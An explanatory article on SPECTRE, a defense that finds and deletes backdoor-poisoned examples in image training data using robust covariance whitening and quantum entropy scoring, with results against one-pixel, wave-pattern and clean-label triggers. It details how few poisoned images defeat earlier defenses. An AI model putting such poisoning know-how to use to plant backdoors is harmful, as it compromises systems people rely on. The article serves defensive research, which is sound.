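# SPECTRE: a backdoor defense based on robust whitening, and how well it has held up

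## What problem was SPECTRE built to solve?

SPECTRE (Spectral Poison Excision Through Robust Estimation) is a method for finding and deleting examples that an attacker has planted in a neural network's training data. Hayase, Kong and colleagues introduced it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. The planted examples create a *backdoor*. A network trained on them classifies ordinary inputs correctly, but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input carries a certain mark, the *trigger*. Earlier defenses could find such examples when the attacker had planted many. SPECTRE is meant for the harder case, in which the attacker plants too few for those defenses to detect but enough for the backdoor to work.

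### A backdoor made of one pixel

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to copy some training images, stamp a trigger on each copy, give the copies a false label and add them to the training set. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, did this to a street-sign classifier, using a sticker as the trigger. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. For handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner of the image worked as the trigger. The network gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of the digits with the pixel, while its error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Testing a model on held-out images, the usual check before deployment, therefore doesn't detect the backdoor, because those images don't carry the trigger.

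The running example in the SPECTRE paper applies the one-pixel attack to CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. The attacker takes pictures of trucks, sets one pixel at a fixed position to a fixed color, labels the pictures "deer" (the *target class*) and adds them to the training set. Nothing else in these pictures suggests a deer, so the network can fit them most easily by treating the pixel as a sign of deer. (Standard training also flips and shifts the images at random, so the pixel can land in as many as 162 places, about 16% of the image. This probably makes the network sensitive to that color over a region.) After training, the network classifies a truck with the pixel as a deer.

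The *poison count*, εn, is the number of poisoned examples, and the *poison fraction*, ε, is that number divided by n, the number of clean examples in the target class. With 5,000 clean deer, 125 poisoned trucks make ε = 2.5%, though they are only 0.25% of the whole training set. They are enough for an *attack success rate* of 63%, meaning the network assigns 63% of triggered test images to the target class. With 500 poisoned trucks, the rate is 94%. Accuracy on clean test images stays around 93% throughout.

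Attacks on larger datasets may need an even smaller fraction of poisoned examples. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) inserted about 50 images into a face-recognition training set of some 600,000 and got attack success rates above 90%. A defense that needs hundreds of poisoned examples to detect any of them would miss an attack of this size.

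### What the attacker and the defender can do

SPECTRE takes its *threat model*, the list of what each side knows and controls, from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018). The attacker has the training data, knows the network's architecture and the training method, and can insert examples, but does not run the training. The attacker wants the network to classify triggered inputs as the target class while its accuracy on clean inputs stays unchanged, so that nobody becomes suspicious.

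The defender runs the training and holds the complete dataset, including the poisoned examples, but has no trusted set of clean ones. This restriction matters because many other defenses start with trusted clean data. Some use it to calibrate an outlier detector, and others retrain the suspect network on it until the backdoor is gone. Someone who has scraped or crowdsourced a dataset may have no such data.

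The attacker in *BadNets* has more control than the one SPECTRE assumes, because that attacker trains the model and hands it over finished, leaving the defender no dataset to clean. The attacker in the other 2017 paper, on face recognition, has less knowledge and knows neither the model nor the data. SPECTRE's threat model allows the attacker to know more, but the one-pixel attack doesn't use that knowledge, so anyone able to slip labeled images into the dataset could carry it out.

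### Representations, covariance and whitening

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. The activations that one hidden layer produces for an image are that image's *representation*. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the representation comes from a late layer of a 32-layer network and has 4,096 entries, so each training image becomes a point in 4,096-dimensional space. The images labeled "deer" form a cloud of points, and the defender wants to know whether some of them are separated from the rest.

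Poisoned images often separate from clean ones in a network's later layers. Tran and colleagues suggest this happens because the trigger alone predicts the label, so training rewards the network for amplifying whatever activations respond to it. The raw pixels show no usable separation, because natural photographs vary so much that one altered pixel is lost among the other differences.

To describe the shape of a cloud, statisticians use its *covariance* matrix. For n points hᵢ with mean μ it is

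Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

If v is a vector of length 1 and Σ is the covariance matrix of the points, then vᵀΣv is the variance of the points along v, which measures how far they spread in that direction. The *top principal direction* is the direction with the largest variance. Each later principal direction has the largest variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. In a cigar-shaped cloud of points, the top principal direction runs along the length of the cigar.

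*Whitening* rescales the cloud of points so that its spread is equal in every direction. It subtracts the mean from each point and multiplies the result by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix. This shrinks the long axes and stretches the short ones, so the covariance becomes the identity matrix.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows why this could help. Suppose the clean deer have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along the other, and 125 poisoned trucks lie 6 units away along the narrow axis. The trucks raise the variance on the narrow axis from 1 to about 1.9, but the variance on the long axis is 100, so the top principal direction still runs along the long axis, where trucks and deer overlap. Whitening with the covariance of the deer alone gives the deer variance 1 on both axes. The trucks still raise the variance on the narrow axis to about 1.9, so the top principal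 direction now points at the trucks. The defender cannot compute the covariance of the deer alone without knowing which images are deer, so SPECTRE estimates it from the mixture using a robust method, which is the "robust" in its name.

### The spectral signatures defense

SPECTRE was built to improve on an earlier defense that does no whitening. Tran and colleagues named that defense "spectral signatures", after the trace that poison leaves in the spectrum of the representations (the variances along their principal directions). The SPECTRE paper calls it the PCA defense, after principal component analysis.

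1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Take all images with one label, compute their representations hᵢ and subtract the mean μ.
3. Find the top principal direction v of the centered representations.
4. Give each image the outlier score τᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ)·v)², its squared distance from the mean along v.
5. Delete the 1.5εn images with the highest scores.
6. After doing this for every label, train a new network from scratch on what is left.

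The factor 1.5 is a safety margin, but it means deleting clean data. With 500 poisoned examples, the defender deletes 750 images from the target class, at least 250 of them clean. Since the defender does not know the target class, the original procedure also deletes 750 images from each of the other nine classes. This barely reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which stayed between about 92% and 93%.

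The method works when the poison is heavy enough to turn the top principal direction toward itself. If a share ε of the points has a mean that differs from the mean of the others by a vector Δ, the mixture gains extra variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ. (Here ε is a share of the whole mixture, which for small amounts of poison is nearly the same as the ratio defined above.) Tran and colleagues prove a sufficient condition. Let σ² be a bound on the variance of each group in every direction. If

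‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold on the score separates the groups, with less than a share ε of each on the wrong side. At 500 poisoned examples among 5,000 clean ones this asks for a distance of about 8σ between the two means, and at 125 for nearly 16σ. The authors made no effort to find the best constant, and the method can succeed where the condition fails, but the trend is the important part: the less poison there is, the farther out it has to lie. Note also that σ has to cover the widest direction of the clean cloud, even if the poison lies along a narrow one.

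In their experiments, which used 250 or 500 poisoned images and triggers of one pixel or a small shape, the defense did very well. With horses as the source class and deer as the target, it removed all 250 poisoned images, and the attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 1.1%, compared with 1.0% for a network trained on clean data. In the worst case they reported for this network architecture, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the success rate after retraining was only 2%. They did not report results for fewer than 250 poisoned images.

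### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a second defense from the same year that also needs no trusted data. For each class, it takes the activations of the last hidden layer, compresses them to 10 dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearer of two moving centers. A poisoned class should split into clean and poisoned images. But k-means also splits a clean class in two, so the defender needs another test to tell whether a class is poisoned. The defender can check whether one group is suspiciously small, or measure how well two clusters fit the data. Chen and colleagues found it most reliable to train a new network without the suspect group and see whether it assigns those images to their given label or to another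 class.

Their detection results were close to perfect on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, always with 10% or more of the class poisoned. The spectral signatures defense also has little trouble at those poisoning rates. With a subtler trigger, the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10, poisoned and clean representations do not separate well, according to the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021).

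Hayase and colleagues found the same when they reran the method on their poisoned truck images. They gave it an oracle that always identified the group with more poison, and had it delete 1.5εn images from that group. With 500 poisoned examples, it removed 375, and the remaining 125 kept the attack success rate at 82%. With 125, it removed 11, while deleting the same number of deer-labeled images at random would have removed four or five.

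### The gap

The same experiments show where the spectral signatures defense fails. The table lists Hayase and colleagues' measurements for the one-pixel attack from truck to deer.

| Poison count (εn) | ε | Attack success, no defense | Poisoned images deleted by spectral signatures | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 94% | 471 | 0.4% |
| 250 | 5% | 89% | 103 | 88% |
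| 125 | 2.5% | 63% | 0 | 83% |
| 62 | 1.2% | 33% | 0 | 52% |
| 31 | 0.6% | 7.5% | 0 | 2.3% |

The defense is reliable from roughly 512 poisoned examples upward, but between about 64 and 256 it finds little or nothing, even though the backdoor works. The paper says the attack itself stops working at around 64 examples. That is generous, since the attack still succeeds 33% of the time at that point, but the backdoor does fade quickly below it.

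In these results, the defense does more harm than good at 125 poisoned examples. All of the roughly 187 images it deletes are genuine deer, and the retrained network is more vulnerable than the undefended one. Hayase and colleagues attribute the increase to the loss of clean data, but some of it may be chance, since they retrained only once per defense and losing 187 deer raises ε only from 2.5% to 2.6%. The results at 62 poisoned examples suggest how large the effect of chance can be. There, activation clustering deleted two poisoned images and spectral signatures deleted none, yet the attack success rates after retraining were 30% and 52%. The finding that the defense deletes no poison at 125 is firmer, because it does not depend on the retraining.

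The edges of the gap also depend a good deal on the classes and the trigger. With 250 poisoned examples, the defense caught all the horse images labeled as deer in the 2018 experiments, but only 103 of the truck images labeled as deer in the 2021 experiments.

Hayase and colleagues trace the failure to the shape of the clean data. In real representations, clean images usually spread much more widely along the top principal direction than along the direction that separates them from the poison, as in the invented example with a long and a narrow axis. The older defense never examines the separating direction, so it misses the poison. SPECTRE deleted 122 of the same 125 trucks, and the attack success rate after retraining was zero.

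SPECTRE keeps the overall procedure of the spectral signatures defense but replaces the detector. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, records the representation of every training image and identifies the class the attacker most probably targeted. Within that class, the detector whitens the representations, scores them and deletes the 1.5εn most suspicious images. The defender then trains a new network on the remaining data.

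## How does robust whitening make poisoned examples stand out?

Clean photographs of deer differ in pose, background and lighting, and a trained network's representations keep some of that variation. The spectral signatures defense misses the poisoned trucks when this variation is larger than the shift the trigger causes in their representations.

Hayase and colleagues plotted such a case, an attack with 250 poisoned trucks, half carrying one pixel and half another. Along the top two principal directions, the trucks mix completely with the deer. The trucks and deer are separate in the plane that best distinguishes them, but all the points vary less in that plane.

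### A worked example with two directions

The earlier example with a long and a narrow axis also shows that the result of whitening depends heavily on which covariance is used. The clean deer have variance 100 along the long axis and 1 along the narrow one. Now 2.5% of all the points are trucks, spread like the deer but centered 6 units away along the narrow axis. The mixture still has variance 100 along the long axis, but its variance along the narrow one rises to 1 + 0.025 × 0.975 × 36 ≈ 1.88.

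The table shows what a defender finds after whitening this mixture in different ways.

| Covariance used for whitening | Variance on long axis | Variance on narrow axis | Distance from deer to trucks | Top principal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.88 | 6 | Long axis, which mixes the groups |
| Clean deer only | 1 | 1.88 | 6 | Narrow axis, which separates them |
| All points | 1 | 1 | 4.4 | None |

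Without whitening, the trucks would have to lie about 64 units out, more than ten times as far, before the variance along the narrow axis exceeded the variance along the long one. After whitening with the covariance of the deer, the defender can delete the 3.75% of points farthest out along the narrow axis (1.5 times the number of trucks), and fewer than one truck in a thousand remains.

Whitening with the covariance of all the points gives every direction a variance of 1. That covariance includes the variance from the trucks, so whitening cancels the variance they added. No direction then stands out, and the defender can only measure how far each point lies from the center.

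In two dimensions that would still work, since the trucks remain 4.4 units from the deer. It works badly in 60 dimensions, where the squared length of a clean, whitened Gaussian point averages 60 with a standard deviation of about 11, and the trucks' displacement adds only about 19. More extreme poison would be only a little easier to detect, because the distance between the two means after this kind of whitening cannot exceed 1/√(ε(1 − ε)), which is about 6.4 for 2.5% poison.

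### Reducing 4,096 dimensions to a few dozen

Before SPECTRE estimates the covariance of the clean points, it reduces the dimension of the representations. It subtracts the mean from all the representations with the suspected label and computes their principal directions with a singular value decomposition (SVD). It keeps the top k directions, where k is the *effective dimension*, as the columns of a matrix U with 4,096 rows. Each representation h then becomes Uᵀh, a list of k numbers.

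A single class has too few images to estimate the full covariance matrix accurately. The matrix is 4,096 × 4,096, with about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean images. SPECTRE's robust estimator needs more examples than an ordinary one, on the order of d²/ε² in d dimensions. With d = 4,096 and ε = 2.5%, that is about 27 billion, leaving out constants and logarithms. Hayase and colleagues cite a lower bound which suggests that no efficient algorithm can substantially improve on the d² dependence.

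Projecting to 60 dimensions lowers the figure to about 6 million, still more than a thousand times the number of examples in the class. The theoretical guarantee therefore doesn't cover the CIFAR-10 experiments, and the case for using the estimator there is empirical.

The projection can also discard the poison's signature, because it keeps the directions along which the mixture of clean and poisoned points varies most, the same criterion that misleads the spectral signatures defense. SPECTRE is less vulnerable because the separating direction only has to be among the top k instead of first, but if k is too small, that direction is lost before whitening. If k is too large, the projection keeps directions in which the clean data are poorly behaved, so SPECTRE chooses k separately for each dataset.

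Hayase and colleagues tried two refinements of this step, but neither improved the results. One replaced the ordinary principal directions with robust estimates of the clean data's principal directions. The other learned the directions from one half of the data and projected the other half onto them, so that the directions could not overfit the projected points.

### Why poison cannot hide from the right moment

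Robust estimation is easy in one dimension, where a few corrupted points barely move the median or the interquartile range. In many dimensions, the classical counterparts of these estimators are hard to compute, and fast approximations to them become less accurate as the dimension grows. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) adapted the *filter*, an algorithm they had introduced a year earlier, to run on a laptop in up to a few hundred dimensions. SPECTRE uses their estimator.

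The idea is simplest for the mean. Suppose the clean data have variance 1 in every direction and an attacker controls a share ε of the points. To move the mean by a distance c, the bad points must lie c/ε from the clean mean on average, which adds at least roughly c²/ε to the variance in that direction. With 2.5% bad points, moving the mean by 0.1 requires an average distance of 4 and adds 0.4 to the variance. The defender can therefore find the direction with the largest variance. If that variance is close to 1, the bad points cannot have moved the mean much. If it is well above 1, the bad points lie far out in that direction, and the defender can project the data onto it and cut off the extremes.

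If x has mean zero, its covariance is the mean of the matrix xxᵀ, so robust covariance estimation reduces to robust mean estimation for a more complicated random variable, as described in the survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019). But the argument for the mean relied on knowing how much the clean data should vary. For xxᵀ, that means knowing the fourth moments of x (averages of products of four coordinates), which the defender does not know in advance.

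A Gaussian distribution solves this, because its covariance determines its fourth moments. Let y be a point after whitening, and let A be any symmetric matrix whose squared entries sum to 1. Define the degree-2 polynomial

p(x) = (yᵀAy − tr A)/√2,

where tr A is the sum of the diagonal entries. If y is Gaussian with identity covariance, p has mean 0 and variance 1 for every such A. A polynomial whose variance over the data is well above 1 is therefore evidence of contamination, and the points at which it takes extreme values are the suspects.

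### The filter, step by step

Given points x in k dimensions with mean zero, Diakonikolas and colleagues repeat the following steps.

1. Compute Σ′, the average of xxᵀ over the points still in the set.
2. Drop every point whose squared Mahalanobis norm xᵀΣ′⁻¹x is at least Ck·log(m/τ), where m is the number of points, τ the permitted probability of failure and C a large constant. If this removes anything, go back to step 1.
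3. Whiten the points, y = Σ′^(−1/2)x.
4. Find the polynomial p with the largest variance over the set.
5. If that variance is at most 1 + Cε log²(1/ε) times the Gaussian value, stop and return Σ′.
6. Otherwise evaluate p at every point, find the median of the values, and look for a distance from the median beyond which there are more points than a Gaussian would produce. Drop the points beyond it and go back to step 1.

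The *Mahalanobis norm* in step 2 is the length of a point after whitening. This step catches only extreme outliers. In 60 dimensions with about 5,000 points, C = 1 and τ = 0.1, the cutoff is about 650, while a clean point averages 60. The poisoned trucks from the example fall well below the cutoff.

Steps 4 to 6 find the trucks. Step 3 whitens with the covariance of all the points, which gives the narrow axis a variance of 1, so no test based on variance can detect the trucks. But the distribution is still not Gaussian. Most points lie closer to the center than they would in a Gaussian with variance 1, and a few lie far out on one side. The polynomial p = (y² − 1)/√2, with y measured along the narrow axis, has variance 1 for a Gaussian and about 4.8 for this mixture. It averages about −0.3 for deer and about 12.6 for trucks. Removing the points where p exceeds 5 eliminates around 97% of the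 trucks and fewer than one deer in 5,000. When the loop returns to step 1, the variance of the remaining points along the narrow axis is close to 1 before any whitening, and Σ′ is nearly the covariance of the deer.

The filter chooses its cut so that each pass removes more bad points than good ones. In the version for means, it cuts only at a distance T where the tail holds more than 8·exp(−T²/2ν) of the points, plus a small correction. Here ν measures how widely the clean data spread, and is 1 for a standard Gaussian. Clean points in the tail account for at most about 2·exp(−T²/2ν) of all points, so most of the points beyond the cut must be contamination. The covariance version applies the same reasoning to the values of p, which have heavier tails.

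The version of the filter with a proof can fail to remove outliers in practice. Its cutoff in step 6 is always at least 10·log(1/ε), which is about 37 for 2.5% poison, so the trucks in the example, with values around 12.6, would all survive. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a naive implementation of their original algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic scenarios. They therefore used a heuristic, adjusting a constant in the tail bound by binary search until a pass discards between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points. They report that this drastically improved accuracy, but the proof does not apply to the tuned algorithm. The heuristic also makes the choice of ε matter, since overstating it causes the filter to discard more clean points.

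### Handling an unknown mean

The filter above assumes that the clean data have mean zero. The defender cannot guarantee this by subtracting the ordinary mean, because the poison has shifted it. In the example the shift is only 0.15 units along the narrow axis, but it grows as the poison lies farther from the clean data.

The procedure in Hayase and colleagues' appendix, which they take from the same line of work, gets around the problem with pairs. It splits the points into two halves, matches each point in one half with a point in the other, and computes

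x′ = (xᵢ − xⱼ)/√2.

If two points are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, their difference has mean zero and covariance 2Σ. Dividing the difference by √2 gives x′, which has mean zero and the covariance the defender wants, Σ. The filter can then run on these scaled differences.

Taking differences between pairs of examples halves the sample size and can nearly double the contaminated share, because one poisoned member contaminates a pair. A class with 5,000 clean and 125 poisoned images yields about 2,560 differences, of which up to 4.9% are contaminated, compared with 2.4% of the original images.

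The procedure uses the covariance estimate Σ̂ to whiten the original points, then computes an estimate μ̂ of the clean mean with the simpler filter, which looks for directions with variance above 1. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that this filter works better in practice when it measures distances from the median along the chosen direction, because the poison can shift the average.

SPECTRE then throws the filter's decisions away and keeps only the two estimates. It computes

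h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(Uᵀh − μ̂)

for every image with the suspected label, including the ones that the filter dropped along the way, and passes all of them to the scoring step. A clean image that the filter discarded by mistake is therefore not yet lost. It affects the estimate a little, and its own score decides whether it stays in the training set.

### The error bound and its Gaussian assumption

For Gaussian data with covariance Σ, of which an adversary has replaced a share ε, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that with probability at least 9/10 the filter's estimate satisfies

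‖I − Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2)‖_F = O(ε log(1/ε)),

provided the number of samples is at least on the order of d²/ε², times a power of log(d/ε). The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The expression measures the error after whitening with the true covariance, so an error on a narrow axis counts as much as a proportionate error on a wide one. That is the right measure for SPECTRE, whose signal sits on the narrow axes.

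In the worked example, the ordinary covariance of all the points has an error of 0.88 by this measure. If the trucks moved out to 60 units, the error would rise to about 88. The bound for the robust estimate does not depend on the dimension or on where the adversary puts the points. For ε = 2.5%, ε log(1/ε) is about 0.09, but the bound also includes an unspecified constant factor. According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, the best error any method could achieve is Θ(ε), so the filter is within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. For the mean of whitened data, the corresponding bound is O(ε√log(1/ε)).

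The bound also implies that whitening may not expose poison close to the clean data. Poison at a distance δ, measured in clean standard deviations, adds about εδ² to the variance, so the estimate can absorb it and still meet the guarantee when δ² is comparable to log(1/ε). At ε = 2.5%, that is a distance of about 2, again up to a constant, where the poison overlaps heavily with the clean data anyway.

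The covariance theorem assumes Gaussian data, and neural representations are not Gaussian. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove bounds for the mean under much weaker conditions, down to bounded variance. The covariance filter depends more on the Gaussian assumption because it compares the data's fourth moments with those of a Gaussian. A clean class with heavy tails, or with a small cluster of unusual images, has larger fourth moments, so the filter will start removing clean examples.

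The researchers tested the filter on 20-dimensional genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. Ordinary principal component analysis of this data produces a recognizable map of Europe. Adding artificial noise points made the map unrecognizable, and the filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed some real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset included only four people from Turkey, and the researchers considered it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers.

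SPECTRE could also delete genuine deer images of a rare kind. If the filter drops those images, the estimated variance along their direction will be too small, and whitening will push them outward, toward the high scores that lead to deletion. SPECTRE's removal budget of 1.5εn examples limits the loss, but each genuine deer with an inflated score takes up a removal that might have gone to a poisoned truck image.

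In simulations, the estimator worked with fewer samples than the theorem requires. Diakonikolas and colleagues generated Gaussian data in 10 to 100 dimensions, replaced 5% with noise, and used 0.5·d/ε² samples, which grows with d rather than d². They compared the estimator's error with that of the ordinary covariance of the clean points alone, which is about the best a defender could hope for. In high dimensions, the estimator's error was only about 0.0001 higher, while the closest competitor's was between 0.1 and 2 higher. At 60 dimensions, their formula gives 12,000 samples. A CIFAR-10 class with 5% poison has 5,250 points, less than half as many, and they are not Gaussian.

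Hayase and colleagues made a more direct comparison on real representations. For an attack with 500 poisoned images and three different pixels, they whitened the data once with the robust estimate of the covariance and once with the true covariance of the clean images, which they knew because they had planted the poison. The poisoned images separated from the clean ones in both plots. This is a visual check on one attack, but it tests the step that the theory does not cover.

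### Avoiding a matrix with d⁴ entries

Step 4 of the filter asks for the polynomial with the largest variance, and there are infinitely many to choose from. Finding it is an eigenvalue problem. Write each product yyᵀ as a single vector z with d² entries. The matrix

T = (1/m) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I♭I♭ᵀ,

where I♭ is the identity matrix written out as a vector in the same way, has as its top eigenvector exactly the entries of the matrix A that the filter is looking for.

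T is hard to store because it has d² rows and d² columns, or d⁴ entries. For the full 4,096-dimensional representations, that is about 280 trillion numbers, or more than two petabytes at eight bytes each. Even 100 dimensions need 100 million entries, or 800 megabytes. Diakonikolas and colleagues stopped their covariance experiments at 100 dimensions because they ran out of memory, but took their mean experiments up to 400.

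A defender can find the top eigenvector without ever writing T down. Iterative eigenvalue methods need only the product of T with a given vector, and here the vector is a d × d matrix A in disguise. Its product with T takes two short computations. For every point, compute the number cᵢ = yᵢᵀAyᵢ. Then form

(1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ yᵢyᵢᵀ − (tr A)·I,

which is T times A, again written as a d × d matrix. Rescale the result so that its squared entries sum to 1, use it as the new A, and repeat. Under this procedure, called power iteration, A converges to the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value.

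Memory now has to hold only the m points and a few d × d matrices. With 5,125 points in 60 dimensions, each round takes a few tens of millions of multiplications, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. This speed helps because SPECTRE runs the whole detector many times to search for a good value of k. The projection is still necessary because the shortcut does not fix the shortage of samples.

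### What happens without the robust estimate

Whitening could help even with an ordinary covariance estimate, and the filter adds considerable complexity, so Hayase and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, to find out which parts matter. They compared no whitening, whitening with the ordinary covariance of all the points, and whitening with the robust estimate, keeping the projection and SPECTRE's scoring step in every version.

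Each table cell gives the number of poisoned images removed under these three settings, in that order. In the attacks with several pixels or wave patterns, each poisoned training image carries only one of them, while triggered test images carry all of them. The wave patterns are faint periodic signals over the whole image. In the clean-label attacks, the poisoned images do show deer. The attacker makes them hard to recognize with either a small calculated change to the pixels (ℓ₂) or an image-generating network (GAN), and adds a patch as the trigger.

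| Attack | 125 poisoned | 250 poisoned | 500 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0 / 51 / 124 | 131 / 203 / 249 | 471 / 471 / 500 |
| Three pixels | 0 / 37 / 123 | 0 / 119 / 245 | 153 / 336 / 490 |
| One wave pattern | 0 / 67 / 124 | 2 / 105 / 248 | 19 / 421 / 493 |
| Two wave patterns | 0 / 0 / 124 | 10 / 115 / 248 | 457 / 407 / 493 |
| Clean-label, ℓ₂ | 1 / 125 / 125 | 250 / 250 / 250 | 500 / 500 / 500 |
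| Clean-label, GAN | 79 / 124 / 125 | 246 / 239 / 250 | 500 / 500 / 500 |

For the one-pixel attack with 125 poisoned trucks, the detector finds none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening (the main results list 122). The 74 trucks that ordinary whitening misses are probably enough to keep the backdoor working, since 62 poisoned trucks gave an attack success rate of 33% with no defense. Across the six attacks with 125 poisoned images each, the detector removes 80 of the 750 poisoned images without whitening, 404 with ordinary whitening and 745 with robust whitening. Robust whitening removes at least 98% of the poison in every row of the table.

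Ordinary whitening is enough for the clean-label attacks. It removes every poisoned image in the ℓ₂ attack at all three counts, and in the GAN attack it misses one of 125 and none of 500. Most of these cases are easy even without whitening, but in the ℓ₂ attack with 125 poisoned images, either kind of whitening raises the number removed from 1 to 125. Ordinary whitening can work despite the cap of 1/√(ε(1 − ε)) on the distance between the means, because poisoned points that also vary a lot along several directions can still have large norms. That may be what happens here, though the ablation does not test it.

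Ordinary whitening sometimes works worse than no whitening. With two wave patterns and 500 poisoned images, it lowers the number removed from 457 to 407, and with the GAN and 250 poisoned images, from 246 to 239. When there are many poisoned examples, they can dominate the top principal directions without whitening. Whitening with a covariance that includes them then shrinks the signal that would have exposed them.

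## How does the quantum entropy score decide which examples to remove?

After whitening, each image with the suspected label is a point h̃ in k dimensions. SPECTRE reduces each point to a single score, ranks the images by score, and deletes those with the highest scores.

One candidate score is the squared distance from the center, ‖h̃‖²/k, which counts all directions equally. Another is (v·h̃)², the squared distance along the top principal direction v of the whitened points. This is the spectral signatures score applied after whitening, and it ignores all other directions. Hayase and colleagues found that each fails on some attacks, so SPECTRE uses a compromise between them, the *quantum entropy (QUE) score*.

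### The formula

*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) introduced the score as a general tool for finding outliers. SPECTRE's version scores the m whitened points with the suspected label.

1. Compute Σ̃ = (1/m) Σᵢ h̃ᵢh̃ᵢᵀ, the covariance of all the whitened points, clean and poisoned together.
2. Compute the weight matrix Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖₂ − 1)), where ‖Σ̃‖₂ is the variance along the top principal direction and α is a parameter that SPECTRE sets to 4.
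3. Give each point the score τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀQh̃ᵢ / tr Q.

Here exp is the matrix exponential. It leaves the principal directions of a symmetric matrix alone and replaces each eigenvalue x with eˣ. Q therefore assigns a weight to each principal direction of the whitened points. If λⱼ is the variance along direction j and λ₁ is the largest of these variances, the weight is

wⱼ = exp(α(λⱼ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1)),

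and the score is the weighted average of the point's squared coordinates along those directions.

λⱼ − 1 is the excess variance, which clean data should not produce. Because the formula divides by the largest excess, the top direction always gets a weight of e⁴ ≈ 54.6. A direction with half that excess gets e² ≈ 7.4, and one with no excess gets 1. Dividing by tr Q makes the average score of a clean point about 1 for any α.

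Dong and colleagues' original version divides by λ₁ instead of λ₁ − 1, and the difference matters when the poison is sparse. In the running example, where the whitened variances are 1.88 and 1, the original version would give the narrow axis about 6.5 times the weight of the long one, while SPECTRE's version gives it 54.6 times the weight. The original formula would need an α of about 8.5 to produce the same ratio. SPECTRE's version emphasizes a weak signature as much as a strong one, but it does the same to noise. In a class with no poison, the direction that happens to have the most variance still gets a weight of 54.6.

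### Why it is called quantum entropy

Suppose the defender wants to spread a total weight of 1 over the k principal directions, giving direction j the share uⱼ. Putting everything on the top direction maximizes the weighted variance Σⱼ uⱼλⱼ. Spreading the weight evenly maximizes the entropy −Σⱼ uⱼ log uⱼ, a standard measure of how spread out a set of shares is. Dong and colleagues choose the shares that maximize a mixture of both,

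β Σⱼ uⱼλⱼ − Σⱼ uⱼ log uⱼ,

where β sets how much variance counts against entropy. At the maximum, shifting a little weight from one direction to another must gain nothing, so the derivative βλⱼ − log uⱼ − 1 has to be the same for every direction. That gives uⱼ proportional to exp(βλⱼ). With β = α/(λ₁ − 1), these are SPECTRE's weights after division by their sum.

In its original form, the problem is to find a symmetric matrix U, with no negative eigenvalues and a trace of 1, that maximizes β·tr(UΣ̃) − tr(U log U). Physicists use such matrices to describe the state of a quantum system, and −tr(U log U) is the von Neumann entropy, which measures uncertainty about that state. The score uses the same mathematics but has no other connection to quantum physics.

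The score includes an entropy term because outliers may not all lie in the same direction. An older removal method looks only at the top principal direction, and Dong and colleagues point out that it misses outliers at right angles to that direction. If the outliers are so scattered that no two groups share a direction, only their distance from the center distinguishes them. A score that weights directions according to their excess variance can handle cases in between.

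### From one extreme to the other

The two simple scores, the squared norm and the squared projection onto the top direction v, are the limits of the QUE score. At α = 0, Q is the identity matrix, whose trace is k, so the score is ‖h̃‖²/k. For larger α, the weight of direction j relative to the top one is exp(−α(λ₁ − λⱼ)/(λ₁ − 1)). This shrinks as α grows, until only the top direction counts and the score is (v·h̃)².

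In the example with two directions, the weights at α = 4 are 54.6 and 1. A truck 6 units out along the narrow axis scores 54.6 × 36/55.6 ≈ 35, while a clean deer 6 units out along the other axis scores 36/55.6 ≈ 0.65. The squared norm gives both the same score, 36/2 = 18. In a Gaussian cloud a deer would almost never lie that far out, but real representations have heavier tails.

The two-dimensional example still makes the problem look easier than it is, because SPECTRE typically keeps dozens of dimensions. Suppose the defender keeps 60 dimensions, the clean deer images are Gaussian and the whitening is perfect. The table gives the approximate number of truck images, out of 125, that remain after the defender deletes the 187 highest-scoring images.

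| Where the trucks lie | Squared norm (α = 0) | QUE score (α = 4) | Top direction only (α = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 125 are 6 units out along one direction | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 are 6 units out along one direction, 55 along another at right angles to it | 31 | 1 | 54 |

The squared norm misses about a quarter of the trucks in both cases, because the deer's ordinary variation in the other directions hides the trucks' displacement. The score along the top direction works perfectly when all the trucks lie along it. When the trucks split, it finds the larger group but scores the smaller one like clean data. The QUE score gives the smaller group's direction a weight of about 23, which raises those trucks' average score to about 7, compared with 1 for the deer.

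### What happened on real representations

Hayase and colleagues compared five values of α on three attacks, always deleting 1.5εn images. The table shows how many poisoned images were left.
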